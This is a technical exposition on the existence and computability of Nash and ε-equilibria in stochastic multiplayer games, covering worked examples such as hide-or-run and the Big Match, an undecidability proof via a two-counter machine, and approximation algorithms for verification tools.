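A welfare equilibrium is only the best of the *equilibria*, and other outcomes can have a higher total payoff. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 6. Each player always does better by not cooperating, so the only equilibrium, even with signals, has a total payoff of 2. Tossing a coin to decide which player cooperates would give them an average of 3 each, but the player chosen to cooperate would refuse.

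### What the cars could secure alone

The guaranteed values show how poor the fair Nash equilibrium is. To find car 1's, treat the other two cars as one opponent and let car 1 proceed with probability $p$. The opponent's most damaging choices are to send car 2 into the intersection or to have both cars yield. Car 1 does best when these hurt it equally:

$$-1000p - 5(1-p) = 5p - 10(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac{1}{202}.$$

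Its guaranteed value is then $-10 + 15/202$, or about −9.93. Car 2 has the same guaranteed value because the same numbers apply, with car 3 as the main danger. Car 3's crash penalty is only 100, which gives $p = 1/22$ and a guaranteed value of $-10 + 15/22$, or about −9.32.

In the fair Nash equilibrium, cars 2 and 3 get exactly what they could have secured alone, −9.93 and −9.32. Only car 1 gets more, −9.25 instead of −9.93. Cars 2 and 3 gain nothing because, with car 1 yielding, each proceeds with the probability that a hostile opponent would choose to keep the other's payoff as low as possible. Car 2 could have guaranteed itself −9.93 by proceeding with probability 1/202 instead of 3/22.

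## When does an equilibrium exist?

The three cars at the intersection play a one-shot game, in which each player chooses once. Nash proved in 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as the players may randomise. Existence is harder to establish for a game with many steps, because the game may never end and a strategy has to cover infinitely many histories. Whether such a game has an equilibrium depends largely on the players' objectives. This matters for verification because an equilibrium formula begins with "there exists", so if a game has no equilibrium, the formula is false at every threshold, however well the agents could do together.

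### A fixed number of steps

If the game lasts exactly $k$ steps, we can solve it from the end, a method known as backward induction. With no steps left, player $i$ has nothing more to gain, so $V_i^0(s) = 0$ in every state. Now suppose we already have an equilibrium for the last $k-1$ steps, with values $V_i^{k-1}$. With $k$ steps left in state $s$, we treat the next choice as a one-shot game in which the joint action $a$ gives player $i$

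$$r_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, V_i^{k-1}(s').$$

Nash's theorem guarantees that this one-shot game has an equilibrium. The players use it for the current step, and its expected payoffs become $V_i^k(s)$. No player can gain by changing its later actions, because those already form an equilibrium. Given those later actions, no player can gain by changing its current action either. The result is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy depends on the state and the number of steps left.

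Take hide-or-run, the game in which one player hides behind a rock and the other has a single snowball, and give it a limit of $k$ rounds. The runner fails if time runs out with the snowball still unthrown. Let $v_k$ be the runner's probability of success with $k$ rounds left, so $v_0 = 0$. The one-shot game is then:

| Runner's success probability | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
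| Runner runs | 1 | 0 |
| Runner hides | $v_{k-1}$ | 1 |

The runner does best to run with the probability $p$ that makes waiting and throwing equally good for the opponent:

$$p + (1-p)\,v_{k-1} = 1 - p.$$

This gives $v_1 = 1/2$, $v_2 = 2/3$ and in general $v_k = k/(k+1)$, with $p = 1/(k+1)$. With 99 rounds left, the runner runs with probability 1% and succeeds with probability 99%.

### Discounted rewards

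An equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that a game with discounted rewards has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, even though the game can go on forever.

If every player except $i$ keeps to a stationary profile $\pi$, player $i$ faces an MDP, which has at least one optimal stationary strategy. A stationary strategy is optimal exactly when, in every state, it uses only actions with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Any mixture of two optimal strategies is therefore also optimal, so the best responses form a convex set. If a sequence of profiles converges, and so does a sequence of best responses to them, the limit of the responses is also a best response to the limit of the profiles. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that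 some profile is a best response to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses discounting twice. First, discounting makes payoffs depend continuously on the strategies, because everything after step $t$ contributes at most a fraction $\gamma^t$ of the largest possible payoff. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after the first thousand steps contributes less than 0.005% of it. Second, it ensures that an agent that makes the best choice at every step obtains the value it expects. Without discounting, an agent can postpone success forever, because delay does not reduce the payoff.

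In a discounted version of hide-or-run, a success after $t$ rounds of waiting is worth $\gamma^t$. The same calculation as before gives $v = 1/(2 - \gamma v)$, whose relevant solution is

$$v = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1-\gamma}}, \qquad p = 1 - v.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the runner runs with probability 1/11 in every round, and the value is 10/11.

Stopping games need no discounting, because play is unlikely to last long enough for the distant future to matter. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) show in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that if there are $N$ states in which the game is still running, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability, the chance of still playing after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-p_{\min}^N)^k$, whatever the players do. The bound can be very weak. With ten states and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, it falls by only one part in ten billion every ten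 steps. But the bound tends to zero, which makes payoffs continuous, so the fixed-point argument works and an exact stationary equilibrium exists.

### Hide-or-run without a time limit

Without a deadline or discounting, hide-or-run has no exact equilibrium. Until somebody acts, the only possible history is one in which the runner has always hidden and the opponent has always waited. The runner's strategy is therefore to choose, possibly at random, a round in which to run, or to never run. The opponent likewise chooses a round in which to throw, or never throws. The runner fails exactly when the two choices match. If both choose round 7, the snowball hits, and if both choose "never", the runner never gets home.

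With a limit of $k$ rounds, each player has $k+1$ options and should pick one uniformly at random, which gives the success probability $k/(k+1)$ found above. Without a limit, there are infinitely many options, and no uniform distribution over them exists. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the runner chooses round $t$, and $q_\infty$ the probability that it never runs. These probabilities add up to 1, so the runner can make them all tiny, for instance by choosing uniformly among the first thousand rounds, but it cannot make them all zero. An opponent who matches a choice that has positive probability wins with that probability.

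If the game had an equilibrium, the runner would have to succeed with probability 1, since otherwise it could gain by switching to a strategy that guarantees a probability closer to 1. But whatever strategy the runner uses, the opponent has a response that wins with positive probability, so the opponent would gain by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even among strategies with unlimited memory.

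Taking limits of the equilibria of the limited and discounted versions doesn't give an equilibrium either. As the deadline moves later or $\gamma$ approaches 1, the probability of running in any given round tends to 0. Against an opponent who always waits, the runner succeeds with probability 1 if it runs with any fixed positive probability in each round, but with probability 0 if it never runs. Fixed-point arguments fail because of this jump.

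### Why verification tools use ε

An ε-Nash equilibrium avoids the problem with little loss. Hide-or-run has one for every positive ε, in which the runner has the guarantee of $1-\varepsilon$ described earlier. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore use subgame-perfect ε-equilibria for objectives without a deadline. They state that these exist for every positive ε and all the objectives they consider.

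A smaller ε improves the guarantee but can lengthen the wait. Against a patient opponent, a runner who runs with probability ε each round waits $1/\varepsilon$ rounds on average, so improving the guarantee from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the average wait from 100 rounds to 1,000. An engineer who cares about time should include it in the objective.

The equilibrium algorithms in PRISM-games also require that play eventually settles every player's outcome. That condition excludes hide-or-run, where both players can wait forever. Under this condition, the argument for stopping games shows that an exact equilibrium exists when each player maximizes the probability of reaching a target. PRISM-games still needs an ε because it only approximates the values of a game with no deadline.

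### Games in which players take turns

Hide-or-run depends on simultaneous moves. If only one player moves at a time, exact equilibria exist for the ω-regular objectives, a large class of objectives without deadlines that includes reaching a goal, avoiding a crash forever and returning to a charging station infinitely often. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proves that every finite turn-based game with such objectives has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises and every strategy needs only finite memory.

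Their proof relies on threats. Each player starts with a strategy that secures its guaranteed value after every history that can arise, even if the others have played badly. If player $j$ departs from the plan, the others notice immediately because the plan involves no randomness, and they all switch to a joint strategy that limits $j$ to its guaranteed value. Player $j$ was already getting at least that much, so it gains nothing by deviating.

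An equilibrium requires more than strategies that each secure their player's value from the start of the game, a point that an earlier proof by other researchers overlooked. In Ummels and Wojtczak's counterexample, player A can pass the move to player B, who then decides whether A wins alone or both win. B can't guarantee itself any chance of winning from the start, because A might not pass the move, so a strategy in which B lets A win alone counts as optimal for B. But no equilibrium has that outcome, because once B has the move, it does better by choosing for both to win.

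This proof doesn't work when players move simultaneously, because they may not have optimal strategies, as in hide-or-run, and they often have to randomise. If a runner is supposed to run with probability 1% and runs in the first round, nobody can tell whether it deviated or followed its strategy. Even in turn-based games, the threats only produce a Nash equilibrium, not necessarily a subgame-perfect one, since punishing player $j$ may hurt the players who do it.

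### Why papers seem to disagree

Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was an open problem whether Nash equilibria exist for objectives without a deadline. In 2026, He and Parker wrote that such equilibria may not exist, while Henzinger and Thejaswini wrote that they "are known to exist in stochastic games". Ummels and Wojtczak announce a proof that every stochastic multiplayer game has a Nash equilibrium.

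Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers cover different games. Henzinger and Thejaswini study stopping games, where the fixed-point argument works. Ummels and Wojtczak define a stochastic multiplayer game as one in which only one player moves at a time. He and Parker allow simultaneous moves and unlimited play, and exact equilibria can then fail to exist, as in the hide-or-run game.

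The word "open" in the 2020 paper was a reasonable description for games where every player has a target to reach, because the simple hide-or-run counterexample doesn't settle the question for them. Hide-or-run has no equilibrium only because the opponent wins if both players wait forever. In the probability version of the PRISM-games equilibrium formulas, each player instead maximizes its probability of reaching a target. If the opponent scores only by hitting the runner, there is an exact equilibrium in which the runner hides until the opponent throws, and the opponent throws in the first round. The runner gets home with probability 1, and the opponent cannot do better because it cannot hit a hidden runner.

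The title of *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) is another apparent contradiction, because the paper obtains existence by changing the definition of a randomised strategy. Under the usual definition, the probabilities of infinitely many separate events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without that rule, the runner could run with probability 1 even though each particular round, and never running, had probability 0. A snowball thrown in any fixed round would then hit it with probability 0. A computer can't draw a round from such a distribution, but it can approximate one by choosing uniformly among the first thousand rounds. The paper itself requires an equilibrium of an infinite game to connect to equilibria of large finite models.

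### Long-run averages

A natural objective for systems with no final goal, such as robots that patrol a warehouse, is the average reward per step over an unlimited time. No finite stretch of play affects this average, so only the distant future matters, whereas discounting gives it little weight.

The Big Match, a game Gillette introduced in 1957, shows how much harder this makes the players' task. Each day player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to guess it, scoring 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first time player 1 guesses 1, that day's score repeats every day from then on. The value of the game is 1/2, but no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 guesses 1 with the same positive probability each day, player 2 can always pick 0, and player 1 will eventually guess 1 and score 0 from then on. If player 1 never guesses 1, player 2 can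 always pick 1, and player 1 never scores.

Blackwell and Ferguson found a good strategy for player 1 in 1968. Player 1 counts how many more 0s than 1s player 2 has picked. If the difference is $d$, player 1 guesses 1 with probability $1/(d+N+1)^2$, where $N$ is a constant chosen in advance. This guarantees an average payoff of $N/(2(N+1))$, or 0.495 for $N = 99$. No strategy guarantees exactly 1/2, so this game too has only ε-equilibria.

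Researchers usually look for a *uniform* ε-equilibrium, a single profile that is an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long finite version of the game. Agents that follow such a profile don't need to know how long they will operate. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that these profiles exist in all finite two-player zero-sum games, and Vieille extended the result in 2000 to all finite two-player games.

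With three players, stationary strategies can fail even when nobody's interests are directly opposed. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze showed this in 1997 with a game in which each player continues or quits in every round. Everyone gets 0 per round until somebody quits. After that, each player receives the same payoff in every round forever:

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
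| 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players quit with fixed positive probabilities $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in every round. If player 1 quits now, it expects $1 - x_3$. If it never quits, it expects $x_3(3-2x_2)/(x_2+x_3-x_2x_3)$. It is willing to quit only if the first number is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

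$$x_2(1+x_3^2) \ge x_3(2+x_3).$$

This can only hold if $x_2 > x_3$. The payoffs are cyclically symmetric, so player 2 is willing to quit only if $x_3 > x_1$, and player 3 only if $x_1 > x_2$. These three conditions contradict each other. Profiles where only one or two players ever quit are not equilibria either. For example, if only player 1 quits, player 3 gets 0 and could get 1 by quitting immediately. Flesch and colleagues showed that for small ε there is also no stationary ε-equilibrium.

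The game does have an equilibrium in which the players take turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. In the first round, player 1 expects a payoff of 1 whether it quits or continues, and players 2 and 3 can't gain by quitting early.

### More than two players in 2026

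Nobody knows whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform ε-equilibrium. Solan noted in *Uniform Equilibrium* that no one had found a counterexample. Neyman still called the question a foundational open problem in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, dated July 2026.

Researchers have proved that equilibria exist in several classes of games. Neyman lists games where players take turns and three-player absorbing games, where play can leave only one state, as in the quitting example. Irreducible games, where play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do, even have stationary equilibria. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) studies absorbing games with any number of players, where everyone gets 0 before absorption and a positive payoff afterwards.

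The most recent progress concerns games of timing, in which players choose when to stop and the payoffs depend on who stops first and when. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz, November 2026) proves that every three-player game of this type has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε if the payoffs are integrable. (The paper calls these "stopping games", although play need not end.) It leaves open whether the same is true in general for four or more players.

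They do prove it for any number of players who keep observing enough shared randomness, such as an endless series of fair coin tosses. The players use these observations to coordinate, instead of a public random signal. The result requires time to pass in separate steps. Earlier research had shown that some three-player games in continuous time have no approximate equilibrium.

Solan and Vieille proved that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a correlated ε-equilibrium for long-run averages if a device can send the players private signals during the game. An autonomous device is enough. Signals help make threats effective in games with simultaneous moves. If the device chooses the random actions and later reveals what it recommended, the players can check whether everyone obeyed and punish anyone who didn't.

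*Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* (Flesch, 2023) extends the result on signals, which covered average payoffs, to a much wider range of payoffs that may depend on the entire run. Even without signals, every game in that class has an ε-equilibrium from at least one point in its play, though not necessarily from the start.

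## Which equilibrium values can be computed at all?

Knowing that a game has an equilibrium is of limited use to a designer, because the equilibrium may be bad. Suppose two robots have to carry a table. Each can lift its end or drive away, and they succeed only if both lift. Both lifting is an equilibrium, but so is both driving away, since neither can carry the table alone. An algorithm that finds *some* equilibrium may return the second one. Ummels and Wojtczak point out that an earlier algorithm for turn-based games can return an equilibrium in which every player loses with probability 1, even if the game has another in which every player wins with probability 1.

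A designer usually needs to solve the *constrained existence problem* instead: given a game and an interval $[x_i, y_i]$ for each player $i$, does the game have an equilibrium $\sigma$ with

$$x_i \le \mathbb{E}^{\sigma}(X_i) \le y_i \quad\text{for every } i\,?$$

The equilibrium formula for the two robots on the grid is an example, with the interval $[1,1]$ for both robots.

A program can answer the corresponding question for guaranteed values. In a turn-based game where player 1 tries to reach a target, player 1 and its combined opponents each have an optimal strategy that uses neither memory nor randomness. Only finitely many such strategies exist, so a program could try them all. The question for equilibria is *undecidable* in general, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every game.

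### A game that simulates a computer

Ummels and Wojtczak prove that even the question of whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1 is undecidable for turn-based games with ten players, in which each player either wins or loses. They prove this by turning a *two-counter machine* into a game. The machine has a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers, and it can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether the counter is zero. These operations are enough to carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it runs forever.

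The game proceeds in rounds, one for each instruction. Player 1 chooses the next instruction when the program branches, and player 0 keeps track of the counters. In each round, the simulation ends with probability 1/4 in an audit of the first counter and with probability 1/4 in an audit of the second. Otherwise the next round begins.

The states of a finite game can't hold an arbitrarily large number, so player 0 has to store the counters in its strategy. A counter with value $i$ is encoded as the probability $1/2^i$ that an audit in this round passes through a certain marked state. Adding 1 to the counter halves this probability, and subtracting 1 doubles it. The counter is zero when the probability is 1.

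Other players make sure that player 0 does this correctly. Each counter has two overseers, A and B, and exactly one of them wins when the counter is audited. From any round onwards, the probability that the game ends with an audit of this counter is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = \tfrac12$, so the overseers' winning probabilities add up to 1/2. Either overseer may also quit at the start of a round, in which case player 0 loses. Quitting gives A a payoff of 1/3 and B a payoff of 1/6. A therefore quits if its probability of winning is below 1/3, and B quits if its own is below 1/6, which happens exactly when A's is above 1/3. Player 0 can thus win with probability 1 only if A's probability of winning is exactly 1/3.

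Now suppose the next instruction adds 1 to the counter. Let $c$ be the stored probability in this round and $c'$ the one in the next round. Ummels and Wojtczak design the audits so that the probability that A wins in one of these two rounds is

$$\tfrac14\Big(1 - \tfrac{c}{4}\Big) + \tfrac{c'}{8} \;=\; \tfrac14 - \tfrac{c}{16} + \tfrac{c'}{8}.$$

With probability 1/4 the game continues beyond both rounds, and A is then in the same position as before. Since $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, the expression above must always equal 1/4 for A's overall probability to always be 1/3, which requires $c' = c/2$.

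For example, when a counter goes from 3 to 4, the stored probability should change from 1/8 to 1/16. If player 0 leaves it at 1/8, A's probability of winning rises by 1/128 and B's falls by 1/128, so B quits. The other instructions use different weights in place of 1/8. In a test for zero, the probabilities balance only if $c = 1$, so player 1 cannot falsely claim that a counter is zero.

A pair of overseers compares one round with the next, so a second pair has to compare that next round with the one after it. Each of the two counters needs two pairs, which makes eight overseers, and players 0 and 1 bring the total to ten players. If the machine runs forever, player 0 can keep correct records forever, and the game has an equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. If the machine halts, no such equilibrium exists. An algorithm for the constrained existence problem could therefore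 decide whether any given machine runs forever, and no algorithm can do that.

This works even though the game lasts only two rounds on average, because an equilibrium has to specify what happens in every round that can occur. The game reaches the hundredth round with probability $1/2^{99}$, but if an overseer could gain anything by quitting then, the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

### Restrictions that do not help

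Banning randomised strategies does not make the problem decidable, because player 0 can use the game's own randomness. During an audit, play can return repeatedly to a state that player 0 controls, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the audit ends instead. To represent the number $i$, player 0 lets this loop repeat $i$ times and then moves to the marked state. Nine players are enough in this case, since one player can take over the roles of players 0 and 1.

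The problem is still undecidable if strategies must have finite memory but no limit is fixed in advance. Ummels and Wojtczak prove this for 14 players, or 13 if the strategies are deterministic. The requirement also excludes some equilibria. If the machine just adds 1 forever, for example, player 0 needs unlimited memory because it has to produce a different probability in every round.

Restricting players to finite memory makes the problem slightly easier. A program can list all deterministic finite-memory profiles and check them one by one, so it eventually finds a suitable equilibrium if one exists, but it searches forever if none does. Without the memory limit, no program can confirm every case in which a suitable equilibrium exists.

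Ummels and Wojtczak note in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Simple Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (2009) that their negative results also apply to subgame-perfect equilibria. Restricting the problem to stopping games does not make it easier. Henzinger and Thejaswini observe that the game in the proof always ends with probability 1, so it is already a stopping game.

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) proves that the problem remains undecidable for turn-based games without chance moves if the players can still randomise. If players move simultaneously, as in hide-or-run, it is even undecidable whether a game without chance moves has any Nash equilibrium. If the strategies must also be deterministic, the problem becomes decidable and is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial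 time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

### Stationary strategies

A stronger restriction forbids memory altogether. If the strategies are stationary and deterministic, there are finitely many profiles. To check one, a program computes every player's value. Then, for each player $i$, it fixes the other players' strategies and solves the resulting MDP to see whether player $i$ could do better. Each check takes polynomial time, and the constrained existence problem is NP-complete for turn-based games.

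There are infinitely many randomised stationary strategies, but a finite system of equations and inequalities describes the equilibria among them. The unknowns are the probability of each action in each state, the players' values, and the best values they could get by deviating. The value of a state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. These weights depend on the action probabilities, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Further inequalities ensure that no player gains by deviating and that every value lies in its interval.

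The problem therefore belongs to ∃ℝ, the *existential theory of the reals*. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. It includes all of NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with polynomial memory. Hansen and Sølvsten showed in 2020 that the constrained existence problem for stationary Nash equilibria is ∃ℝ-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class.

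One source of difficulty is that the solutions may be irrational. Ummels and Wojtczak describe a game with four players and a parameter $p$, in which player 0 decides with what probability $x$ to keep the game going. Player 3 benefits from a long game and wins with probability $p/(1-(1-p)x)$. Players 1 and 2 can each leave with a payoff of 1/2, which would make player 0 lose. They are willing to stay only if

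$$(1-p)\,x^2 - 2x + 1 \ge 0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad x \le \frac{1}{1+\sqrt p}.$$

When $x$ is as large as possible, player 3 wins with probability $\sqrt p$. For $p = 1/2$, player 0 continues with probability $2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.586$, and player 3 wins with probability about 0.707.

Combining several copies of this game can make the answer depend on whether a sum of square roots, such as $\sqrt{d_1} + \dots + \sqrt{d_n}$, is at least some whole number $k$. This comparison can be hard because the sum and $k$ may agree to many decimal places before they differ. Since the 1970s, nobody has shown that it is in NP, or even in the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of larger classes built on top of NP.

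The probabilities can also be extremely small. Asadi, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games*, construct a game with five players and a chain of $n$ components. The equilibrium conditions force a probability in each component to be the square of the one before. Since the first is 1/2, the last is

$$\frac{1}{2^{2^n}}.$$

With only 11 components, every stationary equilibrium with the required payoffs contains the probability $2^{-2048}$, which is smaller than any positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent.

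A search restricted to stationary strategies can also miss the equilibrium a designer wants. Ummels and Wojtczak give an example where players 1 and 2 can each divert play to the same state, where player 0 decides which of them to reward. If player 0 remembers who diverted play, it can reward the other one, so neither has a reason to divert play. Without memory, at least one of them gains by diverting play, and no equilibrium gives player 0 any chance of winning. Henzinger and Thejaswini object to stationary strategies for robots because they make a robot behave the same way every time it returns to a location. A designer can include a fixed amount of memory in the model's states, but this makes the model larger.

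### Accepting approximate answers

In the two-counter game, an error in a round that almost never happens can break a Nash equilibrium. It does not break an ε-Nash equilibrium, because an overseer who could gain only $1/2^{99}$ has no reason to act. This suggests an approximate version of the problem, in which an algorithm must answer "yes" if an exact equilibrium meets the constraints and "no" if no ε-equilibrium comes within ε of meeting them. In between, either answer is acceptable.

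Asadi and colleagues solve this problem for stationary strategies in turn-based games. Their algorithm guesses a strategy profile with probabilities in floating-point form $m \cdot 2^e$, which can express $2^{-2048}$ briefly because only the exponent $-2048$ has to be stored. The algorithm must not round such a number to zero because, as in hide-or-run, a tiny probability of acting in each round has a very different effect from never acting. The relative error is therefore what matters, and Solan proved that if every transition probability in a system with $n$ states changes by a relative error of at most $\eta$, the probability of reaching a target changes by at most $4n\eta$.

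After guessing a profile, the algorithm checks whether any player could gain too much by deviating. This puts the problem in FNP^NP, the class of search problems for which a program with access to a solver for NP problems can check a guessed solution in polynomial time. The result is theoretical, since the proof uses at least $1000n^2$ bits of precision, or ten million bits for a game with 100 states. Asadi and colleagues also show that the yes-or-no version is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They conjecture that ε-equilibria never need such tiny probabilities, which would place the problem in NP.

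Henzinger and Thejaswini removed the restriction to stationary strategies in July 2026, for stopping games in which players may move simultaneously. Their algorithm relies on the fact that a stopping game is unlikely to last long. Suppose the game has $N = 3$ states in which it is still running, every transition that can occur has a probability of at least $p_{\min} = 1/2$, payoffs lie between $-R$ and $R$ with $R = 1$, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. By the earlier bound for stopping games, the probability that it is still running after $3k$ steps is at most $(1-(1/2)^3)^k = (7/8)^k$. Let $K$ be the smallest whole number with

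$$\Big(\frac78\Big)^K \le \frac{\varepsilon}{8R} = 0.0125.$$

This gives $K = 33$, or $KN = 99$ steps.

Any exact equilibrium can be truncated by having the players follow it for 99 steps and then switch to arbitrary memoryless strategies. The probability that the game is still running at the switch is at most 1.25%, and payoffs differ by at most 2, so each player's value changes by at most 0.025. The value of a deviation also changes by at most 0.025, so no player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating from the truncated profile. Every exact equilibrium therefore has a 0.05-equilibrium whose values are within 0.025 of its own and which needs only 99 steps of memory.

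Increasing the precision by reducing ε to 0.001 only raises the memory to 204 steps. The size of the game has a much larger effect. With ten states and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the same bound for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is more than 400 billion steps.

Even with 99 steps of memory, a strategy is too large to write down, because it must specify an action for every history up to that length. Henzinger and Thejaswini therefore record only two numbers per player, which make up the profile's *characteristic vector*. For player $i$, $\chi_i^{\text{reg}}$ is its expected payoff if everyone follows the profile, and $\chi_i^{\text{dev}}$ is the most it could get by deviating. The profile is an ε-equilibrium exactly when $\chi_i^{\text{dev}} \le \chi_i^{\text{reg}} + \varepsilon$ for every player.

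The algorithm works backwards, as in backward induction, but for each state it keeps a whole set of possible vectors instead of a single solution. It starts with the vectors of strategies without memory. To add one step in state $s$, it considers every way for the players to randomise, with $\alpha_j(a_j)$ as the probability that player $j$ chooses $a_j$. For every joint action $a$ and next state $s'$, it also selects a vector $\chi(a,s')$ from the set already computed for $s'$. The new vector is then

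$$\chi_i^{\text{reg}} = \sum_{a,\,s'} \Big(\prod_j \alpha_j(a_j)\Big)\, \delta(s,a)(s')\; \chi_i^{\text{reg}}(a,s'),$$

$$\chi_i^{\text{dev}} = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_{-i},\,s'} \Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \alpha_j(a_j)\Big)\, \delta(s,a)(s')\; \chi_i^{\text{dev}}(a,s').$$

The selected vector may depend on $a$, so these sets account for profiles, including threats, in which the other players react to what a player has just done.

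Since there are infinitely many vectors, the algorithm divides the space into small boxes and records which boxes contain a possible vector. Rounding errors add up over the 99 steps, so the boxes in the example can be at most 0.0005 wide. Each number then has 4,000 possible intervals, and a vector in a two-player game has four numbers, so there are about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ boxes for every state. The algorithm is impractical, but it proves that the problem can be solved by an algorithm. Its running time is exponential in the size of the game and polynomial in the number of digits of ε.

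If the algorithm answers "no", no exact equilibrium meets the constraints. If it answers "yes", there is an ε-equilibrium whose values are within ε of the required intervals.

Henzinger and Thejaswini also prove that the approximate problem is PSPACE-hard, even for turn-based stopping games. They encode logical formulas of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$…". One player, Eve, chooses the values that follow "there is", and chance chooses those that follow "for every". Chance then picks a clause, and Eve has to point to a part of it that is true. If she points to a false part, another player loses. That player could have ended the game earlier with a payoff of 1, so they would have deviated. It is still unknown whether the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and whether it is decidable at all for games that may go on forever.

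### Agents that look only at the best or worst case

Another way to avoid undecidability is to change what the agents care about. In *Finding equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025) consider a choice between \$1 for certain and a lottery ticket that pays \$40 with probability 1/40 and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected value of \$1, but someone who urgently needs a dollar would take the dollar, and a gambler might prefer the ticket.

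The *entropic risk measure* expresses such attitudes with a number $\rho$. An agent with parameter $\rho$ values a random payoff $X$ at

$$M_\rho[X] = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\rho X}\big].$$

If $\rho$ is positive, bad outcomes have more weight and the agent is averse to risk. If $\rho$ is negative, the agent likes risk. As $\rho$ approaches 0, the measure approaches the ordinary expected value. The certain dollar is worth \$1 for every $\rho$. The ticket is worth

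$$-\frac1\rho \ln\Big(\frac{1}{40}\,e^{-40\rho} + \frac{39}{40}\Big),$$

which is less than 3 cents for $\rho = 1$ and about \$8.50 for $\rho = -0.1$.

In a *risk-sensitive equilibrium*, no player can reduce its own risk measure by changing only its own strategy. With entropic risk, the constrained existence problem is still undecidable, so Brice and colleagues study the limiting cases of the formula. As $\rho$ tends to infinity, the agent becomes an extreme pessimist, who values a profile by the worst payoff that has positive probability. In the opposite limit, the agent becomes an extreme optimist, who values a profile by the best such payoff. The pessimist values the ticket at \$0 and the optimist values it at \$40, and neither valuation would change if the chance of winning were one in a billion.

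With these extreme agents, the constrained existence problem is NP-complete for turn-based games, with no restriction on strategies or the number of players. If all the players are optimists, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Henzinger and Thejaswini extended the NP-completeness result to stopping games with simultaneous moves.

The simulation of a two-counter machine fails here because the overseers no longer distinguish a probability of 1/3 from any other probability strictly between 0 and 1. A strategy also needs much less memory. Its memory records which players' best or worst outcomes it still has to make possible, and whether someone has deviated and must be punished. In a game with $m$ players whose description has size $g$, $m + (m^2+1)\,g$ memory states are enough.

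Extreme pessimism could suit an agent for which any chance of failure is unacceptable. Extreme optimism fits a hacker who can keep trying until an attack succeeds. Because only the possible outcomes matter, a designer doesn't need to know the exact transition probabilities. But the measure is too crude for many engineering purposes. If every route across a warehouse carries some risk of a crash, an extreme pessimist who cares only about crashes has no preference between a route where a crash is nearly certain and one where it happens once in a million trips. Henzinger and Thejaswini suggest studying the *value at risk*, which ignores bad outcomes below a chosen probability, but leave open whether the constrained existence problem is decidable for it.

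### When every player wins or loses for certain

With ordinary expected values, the problem also becomes decidable if the designer specifies for every player whether it should win with probability 1 or 0. The two-counter game falls outside this case because it relies on the overseers having values of 1/3 and 1/6.

Suppose first that every player should win with probability 1. Any strategy profile that achieves this is an equilibrium, because no player can do better. Such an equilibrium therefore exists exactly when a single controller controlling all the players could make them all win with probability 1. This was possible for the two robots on the larger grids.

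Some equilibrium problems specify which players must lose. Ummels and Wojtczak prove that a turn-based game has an equilibrium with the required results exactly when some strategy profile produces those results and never visits a state where a designated loser could deviate and guarantee a positive probability of winning. In all other states, the remaining players can punish a deviation by holding the loser's probability of winning to 0.

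This leads to a simple algorithm that computes the guaranteed values and deletes every state in which a designated loser's value is positive. It then treats the remaining game as an MDP with a single controller and checks whether the controller can produce the required results with probability 1.

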